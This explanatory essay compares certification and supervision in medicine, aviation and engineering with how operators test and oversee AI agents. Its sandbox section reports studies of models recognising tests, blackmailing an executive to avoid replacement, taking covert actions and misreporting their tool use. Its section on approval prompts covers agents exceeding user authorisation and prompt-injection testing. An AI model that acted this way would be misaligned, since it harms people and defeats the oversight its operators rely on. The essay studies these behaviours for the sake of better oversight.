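Hospitals also prepare for July. Young and colleagues knew of programmes that put their best attendings on duty then or added extra checks. A study of 470,000 heart procedures found no July effect, and its researchers credited "direct and strict" supervision of new residents, according to AONL's *Study debunks 'July effect'*. A finding of no extra deaths therefore applies to new doctors working with safeguards, and does not show that they could safely work alone. Most studies did not record how closely new doctors were supervised, so nobody can say how much supervision protected patients.

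### Replacing every agent on the same day

When an operator switches all its AI agents to a new model overnight, the turnover is more complete than in any hospital in July, when new residents start. Attendings, nurses and most residents stay on and can catch a newcomer's mistakes. New residents also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas agents running on the same model, including those that check the others' work, may share the same weaknesses.

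In one study that Young and colleagues cite, fifth-year trainees who were new to a hospital had as many undesirable events as first-year doctors, which suggests that not knowing the hospital can matter as much as inexperience. Similarly, a new AI model might write better code than the one it replaces but misread a company's label for records that nobody may delete. Young and colleagues suggest staggered start dates, lighter workloads and closer supervision for new residents. An operator could copy all three by initially giving the new model a small share of the work and requiring approval for risky actions.

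Replacing an AI model differs from the yearly turnover of medical residents in ways that favour the model's operator. New residents know less medicine than the people they replace, while a new model is often more capable than the old one. The operator can also test the new model on copies of past tasks before the switch, and can bring back the old model if something goes wrong, whereas a hospital cannot bring back last year's graduates.

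Residents learn on the job, and in the cirrhosis study the longer hospital stays gradually returned to normal in the months after July. But a model's weights change only when someone retrains it. If nobody corrects its instructions, memory or tools either, an agent may keep making the same mistake for months, so a period of closer supervision will help only if people use it to find and fix the agent's faults.

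## What a simulator test predicts about real work

An operator can test a new AI model on copies of past tasks before trusting it with live ones. Airlines have similarly trained and examined pilots in flight simulators for decades. Their experience shows that passing a simulator test can be good evidence that a pilot can fly the aircraft, but it is much weaker evidence of how the pilot will respond to something unexpected.

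### Certifying a pilot without the aircraft

Until 1980, US airlines could use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft but not to replace it completely. The FAA changed this by adding Appendix H to its airline rules, according to its *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). How much aircraft time a simulator can replace depends on its quality.

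The FAA therefore has to approve the simulator as well as the pilot. It grades full flight simulators, which reproduce a specific aircraft's cockpit and motion, from Level A to Level D, the most realistic. A simulator qualifies only if its responses match data from the real aircraft within set tolerances. A pilot can earn a type rating for a jet without flying it, but federal regulations then require the whole practical test, except the preflight inspection, to take place in a Level C or D simulator. The pilot's first landing in the real jet may then be on a passenger flight, beside a check pilot.

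A simulator with a high grade can still be unrealistic in some situations. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues used a Level D simulator of the Boeing 737-800 in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*. In a full stall, its original software mostly pitched the nose up or down, while a real aircraft may also roll to one side. Manufacturers had built the software to match the aircraft up to the stall warning and had focused less on what happens after it.

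Examiners test individual manoeuvres, such as an engine failure on takeoff, but airlines also use line-oriented scenarios, in which two pilots fly a simulated trip from start to finish. The crew handles paperwork, radio calls and weather, and the instructor adds problems without stopping to help. *Flight Simulation Scenarios for Commercial Pilot Training and Crew State Monitoring* (Comstock, Prinzel and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA scenarios that include a hydraulic failure, another aircraft's wake and a runway incursion, meaning something on the runway that should not be there. A rater can observe the decisions the crew makes in such a scenario, such as whether to land soon after a hydraulic failure or take time to prepare.

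### Transfer and prediction

Transfer of training is the effect that learning in one setting has on performance in another. Researchers often measure it with the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the aircraft time saved divided by the simulator time spent:

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (aircraft hours needed without the simulator − aircraft hours needed after simulator training) ÷ simulator hours

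Suppose student pilots normally need 10 hours in an aircraft to learn a manoeuvre to the required standard. A similar group trains for 6 hours in a simulator and then needs 7 hours in the aircraft. The ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 6, or 0.5, so each simulator hour saved half an hour of flying. On cost alone, the simulator is worth using if an hour in it costs less than half an hour in the aircraft.

The ratio usually falls as simulator time increases. If 12 simulator hours reduced the flying needed to 5.5 hours, the ratio would be 0.375 overall, but only 0.25 for the last 6 simulator hours. A negative ratio would mean that students had picked up habits in the simulator that they had to unlearn.

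Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts later performance. A simulator can have good transfer but poor predictive validity. For example, it might save every student the same amount of flying time, but if every student gets full marks on its final test, the scores can't be used to identify who will struggle in the aircraft. A regulator needs evidence of transfer to decide whether simulator training can replace flying, while an examiner deciding whether a particular pilot is ready needs evidence of predictive validity.

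### The evidence for skill

There is strong evidence that handling skills learned in a simulator transfer to real aircraft. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) combined the results of 26 experiments, most of them with military jet pilots. Pilots who trained in both a simulator and an aircraft generally did better than those who trained only in an aircraft. Airlines have also relied on simulators for most of their training since the 1980s, which they could hardly have kept doing if new pilots were regularly unable to land real aircraft.

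Medicine has similar evidence for procedures. In *Evaluating the Impact of Simulation on Translational Patient Outcomes*, McGaghie, Draycott and colleagues reviewed research that followed learners from the simulation laboratory to the wards. They concluded that, under the right conditions, the benefits of training carry over to patient care and patients' health. The conditions matter because the best evidence came from sustained research programmes, which probably teach better than an occasional session with a mannequin.

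The best evidence in medicine comes from a 2015 review by Brydges, Hatala and colleagues. *Linking simulation-based educational assessments and patient-related outcomes* found 33 studies that scored health professionals in a simulation and then measured how the same people performed with patients. The studies had 1,203 participants, mostly doctors in specialist training. The table gives the combined correlations. Its last column squares each correlation to show how much of the variation in real work the simulation score accounts for.

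| What researchers measured at work | Studies | Correlation with simulation score | 95% confidence interval | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the person carried out the work | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 26% |
| How long the work took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 | 19% |
| Results for patients | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 | 6% |

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, these figures mean that a doctor who scores in the top half in simulation has about a 67 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance at work, and about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half for patients' results. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. The confidence interval for the correlation with patients' results includes zero, so the five studies do not rule out that simulation scores and patients' results are unrelated.

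Part of the drop from 0.51 to 0.24 is expected, since patients' results depend on much besides the doctor. Brydges and colleagues concluded that well-validated simulations may replace workplace assessment for selected procedural skills, but did not extend this conclusion to clinical work in general.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested the limits of this kind of training in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, and all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented the way pilots practise them in training. When the same emergencies occurred in circumstances that differed from the usual drill, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is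 your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), an account from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

The three emergencies were a stall, an engine failure on takeoff, and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* adds that the pilots took longer to respond to the unexpected versions. The same pilots had just handled the same emergencies well, so a lack of flying skill is unlikely to explain the difference. Geven's explanation was that standard drills give pilots no practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. An examiner who used only the standard drills would have passed every pilot without detecting this weakness.

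The experiment was small, and the paper does not report a check that the pilots were surprised. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) included that check, using questionnaires and measurements of heart rate and sweating. Twenty airline pilots practised stall recovery and then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Before the unannounced stall, the researchers told the pilots to expect an illusion of movement. Just as the stall began, they asked for a rating of motion sickness so that the pilots would look away from their instruments. Half the pilots had the unannounced stall first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

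The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised it less than an hour earlier. The distraction may explain some of the difference, but real emergencies also tend to start while a pilot is busy with something else.

Schroeder and colleagues surprised 45 airline pilots with a stall in a more ordinary setting, a simulated approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington. They described the session as a familiarisation flight and told the pilots to expect to break off the landing at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet, a tailwind rose to 74 knots in five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing. Fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped, the step that the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 got wrong.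 The study had no comparison group that expected the stall, so it cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a procedure that was new to many pilots.

*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes a simulator study by Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain. Forty volunteer crews from a major US airline flew either a high-altitude instrument failure or a low-altitude landing-gear problem with limited fuel. On a scale from 1 to 5, a score of 3 met the FAA's standard for an airline transport pilot, which US airline pilots must meet to get their certificates. Crews without special preparation fell short on average, scoring 2.67 in the first scenario and 2.60 in the second. Every crew eventually recovered, so the low scores reflect poor handling of the problem rather than simulated crashes.

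Other crews in Gillen's study had a briefing and one hour of practice in a simple routine of steadying the aircraft, analysing the fault and then deciding what to do. They averaged 3.72 and 3.70. Training can evidently improve responses to surprise, although the study did not test how long the benefit lasts.

Varied practice may prepare people for unfamiliar problems better than predictable practice. In a Dutch simulator experiment, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a predictable order, with an explanation beforehand. Another ten practised the same kinds of failure in a mixed order, with changing winds and timing, and had to work out what was wrong. All twenty then faced a new combination of failures. Nine of the pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of those with predictable practice.

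During practice, the pilots with varied scenarios took longer to identify some of the failures. An instructor comparing the two groups then could easily have preferred the other group, which later did worse. The session lasted only about half an hour and the test followed soon afterwards, so the experiment provides little evidence about pilots who have trained for years. But it suggests that smooth performance on a predictable test can be a poor guide to readiness.

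### Why judgment is harder to certify

Pilots in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. In airline service, a pilot has to notice a rare problem after hundreds of normal flights. A check with four failures in two hours cannot measure this kind of attention. It measures how well pilots perform when they are alert and trying hard, which may be better than how they usually perform.

Candidates can also largely predict the failures they will face, and a pilot who already knows the likely response needs only the skill to carry it out. Examiners repeat certain events because the rules require them and a standard test treats everyone equally. Pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest oddity during takeoff as an engine failure, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, but real takeoffs go wrong in many other ways. *The Challenge of Aviation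 Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, 2005) notes that pilots practise some emergencies intensively and others never.

Longer lists of emergencies can't fully solve this problem. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the FAA, argues that modern aircraft can be in too many different states for checklists to cover them all, and recommends preparing pilots to adapt. Adaptability is harder to grade fairly, because two candidates who face different surprises have not taken the same test.

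Decisions in a simulator also have no real consequences. A captain who diverts to another airport does not strand 180 passengers, use up the crew's legal working hours or have to justify the expense to the airline. Choosing the cautious option therefore reveals little about what the captain would do on a delayed flight with the airline calling on the radio. The absence of danger can also lead a candidate to take a risk they would never take with real passengers. The lack of consequences affects handling much less, because the pilot still has to correct for a crosswind that pushes the simulated aircraft sideways.

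Airlines partly make up for these weaknesses with annual line checks on real flights, although pilots know a check pilot is watching. Many airlines also analyse data recorded on every flight, which can reveal an unstable approach that no check pilot saw. The simulator remains the only acceptable place to see how a pilot handles an engine fire, so airlines need evidence from both simulators and real flights.

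### Sandboxes for AI agents

An AI agent's equivalent of a flight simulator is a sandbox, a closed copy of a working environment with invented or copied data. Testers might give an agent a fake company's email, files and customer database, ask it to do a job, and record every action. In some ways a sandbox is better than a flight simulator. The command that deletes a file in the sandbox is the same one that deletes a file in the real system, and testers can run thousands of variations overnight. They can also reset the agent's memory and surprise it with the same hazard again, which they can't do with a pilot.

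A good sandbox should predict an agent's technical skill in real work fairly well if its tasks resemble the real ones. It is a weaker test of judgment because the agent may notice signs that the situation is artificial, such as a company with only six emails, a password left in plain view, or a dilemma that is too neat. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

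*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real example, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. This is a problem for setting agents' permissions based on sandbox tests, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

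The study asked the models directly, so it shows that they can recognise tests, but not that they behave differently as a result. Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined behaviour in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) by giving models control of a fictional company's email, where they could find out that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was a test.

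This comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the model sorted the runs itself. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

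Developers' own reports show the same difficulty. In the system card (safety testing report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo Research tested an early version and saw no flagrant misconduct, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo did not think the results would be much evidence either way without considerably more work.

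These percentages are not comparable, because the tests differed and some contained much more obvious clues. They also include only the remarks a model writes down. A model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them, so a low rate does not prove that the test is convincing. Developers have since released newer models, and a rate measured on one model may not apply to the next.

### What developers do about it

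One response is to make tests more realistic by filling sandboxes with ordinary clutter and removing contrived details. OpenAI went further in December 2025 with what it called production evaluations. It took past conversations with users, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The models seldom treated these conversations as tests. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the work as a search, a fault nobody had designed a test for. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a conversation, because the tester must also recreate every file and website the agent might open.

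Developers can also suppress the patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic's researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, though generally no more common than in earlier models. The change gives a rough estimate of how much better the model behaves because it recognises a test. The estimate is inexact because suppressing one pattern can disturb other abilities and may leave some of the recognition intact.

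Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be a poor solution, since the model might still recognise them but leave that out of its written reasoning. Developers would then lose one of their few warnings that a result is unreliable.

It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake a real system for a simulated one, because it may do things there that it would otherwise avoid. Some test environments in 2026 turned out to be connected to real systems. Testers therefore need to block outside access themselves rather than rely on the agent to notice whether a system is real.

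An operator could check how well a sandbox predicts real work by comparing an agent's sandbox results with its early work under supervision. Suppose the agent stops to ask in 95 of 100 sandbox tasks that contain a mismatched customer record. The operator then places equally mismatched but harmless dummy records among the agent's live tasks, with a person approving every change, and the agent asks in only 70 of 100. The sandbox result was too high, and the operator should rely on the lower figure when deciding whether to remove the approval step.

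## What an engineer's signature certifies, and what an approval click does

Many operators rely on a person to approve each of an agent's actions before it runs. Removing that step is risky only if the person was catching mistakes. In engineering, approval is a formal legal act. A licensed engineer seals and signs drawings before anyone builds from them, and state law sets out what the engineer must have done beforehand. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's command usually has no comparable duty.

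### How an engineer earns a seal

Each US state licenses its own engineers. Their licensing boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the examinations and a model law that states can adapt. A typical candidate has an accredited engineering degree and passes the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, which covers what a graduate should have learned. After about four years of supervised work, the candidate takes and passes a second examination, Principles and Practice of Engineering. The model law also requires good character and five references, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026).

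The four years of experience must be progressive, meaning that the work becomes more demanding and carries more responsibility. A supervisor certifies the experience, and NCEES (2024) explains that the certificate should attest to its quality and show that the applicant can take charge of engineering work. Boards generally refuse to credit experience in advance, because they cannot know how good the work will be or whether the applicant will still have the job.

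The supervisor's certificate is the main evidence of judgment in an applicant's file, but it is fairly weak. The supervisor may also be the applicant's employer, and one person's rating can be unreliable, as the Sheffield study of surgical trainees found. The personal references typically cover character and professionalism rather than particular decisions.

About 36 jurisdictions now let engineers take the second examination before they have the required experience. In 2026 an NCEES committee proposed making this the standard in its model rules, though states could keep their own. Some candidates in states that still require the experience first already take the examination elsewhere. Separating the two is reasonable if the examination measures knowledge and the years of practice develop judgment, but passing straight after university doesn't show that a candidate has that judgment.

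An engineering licence covers much more than an entrustable professional activity does. A hospital can entrust a resident with lumbar punctures alone, whereas many states license engineers without restricting them to one branch of engineering. Engineers must themselves decline work outside their competence. North Carolina's rules let them accept only assignments for which training, education or experience has qualified them, according to a summary by the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026). The system therefore depends on engineers to recognise their own limits, although a board can restrict an engineer's area of practice after a disciplinary case.

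### What responsible charge requires

Engineers may seal only work in their responsible charge, which the NCEES model law defines as "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the engineer takes part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions or has authority over the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without involvement in the design does not count. An approval prompt usually requires less involvement, because the user sees one proposed command and may know little about how the agent arrived at it.

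State boards have more specific tests for whether an engineer controlled the work or only stamped someone else's plans. Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to have authority to change or reject work in progress, to communicate continuously with the people doing it, and to be able to answer questions about the decisions behind the design. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* bases its test on what the engineer did, such as choosing the method, setting quality controls, dealing with clients and correcting errors. New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* requires engineers to keep records that show regular and effective supervision.

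States differ on whether responsible charge includes liability. The California Business and Professions Code defines the phrase by the engineer's initiative, skill and independent judgment, and excludes financial liability. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility in its definition, alongside control and supervision. In both states, an engineer who did not control the work cannot meet the definition just by agreeing to take the blame.

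The engineer doesn't have to work alongside the people doing the work, or even employ them. North Carolina's licensing board describes a revised rule that drops the word "employee" and instead requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it (NCBELS, 2024).

Boards can object to a seal even when the plans are sound. In *Bruce F. Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an engineer reviewed, modified and sealed an architect's plans without having supervised the earlier work. Missouri's board sought to discipline him, although nobody claimed the final plans were substandard.

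Some states do accept a later review in limited circumstances. The New Mexico Administrative Code lets an engineer seal plans that another licensed engineer has already sealed, but only if the second engineer reviews them and carries out any necessary tests, calculations or changes.

A seal is also easy to copy. NCEES reports growing complaints about freelance websites where contractors use real engineers' names and seals without their knowledge. Its model rules address part of the problem by requiring a digital signature to be unique to the engineer, verifiable, under the engineer's sole control, and invalid if anyone changes the document afterwards.

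### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The appeal court's opinion, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), describes how a change to the design got through several checks.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways. Suppose each walkway put a load of *P* on each rod. The upper part of each rod carried 2*P*, but its connection to the fourth-floor beam carried only *P*, because the rod held the lower walkway's weight directly.

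The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and the other from there to the second-floor walkway. The upper rods would still carry 2*P*. But the lower walkway now hung from the beams of the upper one, so each fourth-floor connection had to carry both walkways' loads, or 2*P*. It was as if one of two people hanging from a rope had let go and held on to the other person's legs.

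The National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency that investigated, concluded that the connections were carrying at most 31 per cent of the load that the city's building code required them to withstand. Changing the rods had made the design much worse, but the original was also inadequate, with only about 60 per cent of the capacity the code implied.

Two licensed engineers at the structural engineering firm G.C.E. had responsibility for the design. Daniel Duncan ran the project, and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, supervised him and put his seal on the drawings. They had several chances to find the error:

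| Opportunity | What happened |
|---|---|
| Designing the connection | Duncan expected Havens to do it, but his drawings indicated that the engineers already had |
| Sealing the drawings | Gillum neither reviewed the relevant drawing nor made sure that someone else had |
| A question from the architect | Duncan gave an assurance that the two-rod design was safe, without the necessary calculations |
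| A question from the firm's own technician | Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same" as one |
| Approving the fabricator's drawings | The firm skipped the detailed check that its own procedures required |
| A paid review after part of the atrium roof fell during construction | The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory |

The technician noticed the change but was not qualified to approve or reject it. Duncan had the authority to stop the work and should have known that the change needed a calculation, but he treated it as routine. The seal and later approvals made matters worse by giving other people reason to believe that an engineer had checked the connection.

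In January 1986, after 27 days of hearings before a state commission, the Missouri licensing board revoked the licences of both engineers and the firm's certificate to practise. The appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but the court held that custom could not override the statute. By sealing the drawings, Gillum had accepted responsibility for the whole structural project, and he could not delegate that duty to Duncan or Havens. The commission had also found him grossly negligent for his own failure to check the drawing.

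The court added that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had already breached their duty by the time the unsafe design went into the building. A board can therefore discipline engineers for careless decisions that happened to end well. The NOTECHS rule on technical consequences makes it harder for examiners to penalize pilots for such decisions.

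The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) judged Gillum less harshly on the same facts. Its conduct committee recommended expelling him as the engineer of record, but its board found him "vicariously responsible" and not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct, and suspended his membership for three years (ASCE, 2007). Engineers evidently disagreed about how much to blame an engineer who seals a design when someone else did the detailed work.

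The Hyatt case shows that an engineer's seal can identify who is accountable for a failure without preventing it. The threat of losing a licence may make other engineers more careful, but nobody can observe the collapses this prevents.

### Merrimack Valley and the industrial exemption

Much US engineering needs no seal. Under the industrial exemption, many states let manufacturers, and often utilities, use unlicensed engineers for their own products and systems. At the time of the Hyatt collapse, Missouri's law exempted manufacturers' full-time employees whose engineering concerned the company's products. Employers can reasonably argue that product liability and safety regulation already give them reasons to check their work, and that a personal seal adds little when hundreds of engineers contribute to one machine.

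The gas explosions in Massachusetts on 13 September 2018 weakened that argument for utilities. Columbia Gas was replacing old cast-iron pipes in the Merrimack Valley with plastic ones. Sensors that helped control the gas pressure were still connected to an old pipe when a crew took it out of service. When pressure in the disused pipe fell, the control equipment sent more gas into the live network. The resulting fires and explosions killed an 18-year-old man, sent more than 20 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

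The NTSB, which also investigates pipeline accidents, blamed weak engineering management. The company's work plan did not include moving the sensor lines first, and the company did not require the department that knew most about pressure control to review it. Massachusetts exempted utilities from the rule that a licensed engineer must approve such work. In November 2018 the NTSB recommended ending that exemption, and the state changed its law within weeks. The NTSB later urged about 30 other states to do the same for gas projects.

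A licensed engineer might have asked where the sensor lines were connected, but one who reviewed only the pipe drawings could have missed the hazard as easily as the company did, since the drawings were part of the problem. The seal would have helped if it had obliged one person to understand the whole operation and consult the pressure-control staff. An engineer who signed without that knowledge could have repeated the failure at the Hyatt.

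### Sealing work drafted with AI

Engineering bodies have mostly applied the existing duty of responsible charge to AI. In one ethics case that NSPE (2025) announced, an engineer used AI-assisted software to draft plans and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. NSPE's ethics board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to AI tools as such. The board's opinions advise engineers on ethics and do not bind state licensing boards.

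NCEES is still working out what to tell licence holders about AI. In 2026, its education committee listed AI as a possible training topic and linked it to maintaining responsible charge. The committee also suggested a "living AI databank" showing what each state allows, which implies that engineers cannot easily find this out now. NCEES has published newsletter articles on AI for boards and engineers, but no motion on the agenda for its August 2026 meeting had AI in its title.

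The existing tests give fairly clear answers at either extreme. Suppose an AI system produces a complete set of bridge drawings overnight, and an engineer reviews them the next morning and finds no mistakes. The engineer lacks responsible charge under NSPE's definition because they had no part in the design. New Mexico's exception for reviewed plans would not help either, because no licensed engineer had sealed the AI system's drawings. If the engineer instead sets the loads and method, directs the revisions and checks the critical calculations, the AI system functions more like design software or a junior colleague. The difficult cases lie between these two, where an engineer sets a goal and steers the design but could not have worked out its details in the time available.

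### When people approve each action

The best-documented example of approval prompts is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can be set to ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that many users' sessions would instead start in "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks potentially risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies the change with figures on how people handle the prompts. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in persuading customers that its agent can work without interruption.

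Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, but that does not prove they were careless. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9 per cent. Other behaviour suggests impatience, though. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

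Anthropic's experiment gives more direct evidence about how well people review. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

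Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could plausibly explain the difference, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. In its post, Anthropic does not specify whether the researchers chose the timing at random. If they did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Even early in a session, most testers failed to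 stop the command, so shorter sessions alone would not make this kind of review reliable.

Outside the experiment, users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual actions. People seem to engage more with a plan, which describes an aim and a sequence of steps, than with a single line of code. However, a user may reject a plan because it is inelegant or too expensive, so the 39 per cent figure shows that people were exercising preferences, but not necessarily that they would spot a danger.

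### What the experiment leaves open

The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects. An engineer whose mistake could delete a month of her own work or shut down her employer's website might read the prompts more carefully. She would also know what normally happens in that system and might notice an unusual command sooner. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people could catch even fewer subtle ones.

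The experiment also measured only whether the automated check stopped dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the check's value also depends on how often it blocks safe work. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use. The check also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic has since changed the system.

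In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so. The action is related to the request, but the user never agreed to that risk. Similarly, Havens and the architect took the engineers' approval to cover a connection that nobody had properly checked.

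Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs. The sample also came only from flagged sessions on accounts that had agreed to share data.

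Outside organisations tested the system against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a safety testing company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack the agent, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But Trajectory Labs also found that only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

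The evidence strongly suggests that an automated check catches more obvious dangers than a person who must approve one command after another. It does not show that the check is better than an expert who reviews a few important decisions carefully. In both posts, Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### What approval would need to count as responsible charge

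By the engineering boards' standards, approving an agent's commands one at a time is closer to plan stamping than to responsible charge. The user sees the work late and in pieces, and there is often no record of why they agreed. Larger type or a second "are you sure?" prompt would not fix this, because the user would still lack knowledge of the work and control over how the agent does it.

Responsible charge would start before the agent acts. Suppose a company wants an agent to move its payroll records to a new system. A payroll manager and a software engineer agree on the method, which records the agent may access, and where it must stop. They require the old system to stay intact until the totals match. This resembles Oregon's requirement that engineers choose the method and set the quality controls. The agent can then copy records within those limits without asking about each one.

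Before switching off the old system, the agent stops and presents the totals from both systems and evidence that the backup works. The reviewers recalculate a sample of salaries themselves and try restoring a record from the backup. They shouldn't rely on the agent's statement that everything matches, just as the Hyatt's architect should not have had to rely on an assurance unsupported by a calculation. If they find a discrepancy, they need the authority and the time to delay the switch, even if the deadline is that afternoon.

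The approval should apply to one exact action. If the agent changes its command after the reviewers agree, the software should cancel the approval, just as altering a drawing invalidates its digital seal. The record should show who approved the switch, what evidence they saw and what they checked. Another person could then question them about the decision, which is the test Nebraska applies to engineers.

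Reviewers also need to understand the work. Someone who cannot read code may be the right person to decide what a program should do, but cannot take responsible charge of judging whether a command is safe. Operators can test reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its experiment. A reviewer who approves it may need more training, fewer requests to review or better information.

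This kind of review is slow, and requiring it for every spelling correction would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Engineering does not require a seal for every piece of work either. An automated check can screen routine actions so that people can concentrate on those that are hard to reverse or could harm someone else. But the check cannot be held accountable by a board or a customer, so a named person must still be responsible for deciding where to rely on it. If the agent works too fast for anyone to understand and control what it is doing, the operator should treat it as acting alone, however many prompts a person has approved, and limit its credentials accordingly.

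## Taking authority away after errors

Withdrawing authority from someone who has made a serious mistake can protect the next patient or passenger. But people who expect to lose their jobs for admitting errors tend to hide them, and the organisation then learns less about what goes wrong. A "just culture" policy is meant to avoid both problems by treating honest error, risky habit and recklessness differently.

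### Error, risky habit and recklessness

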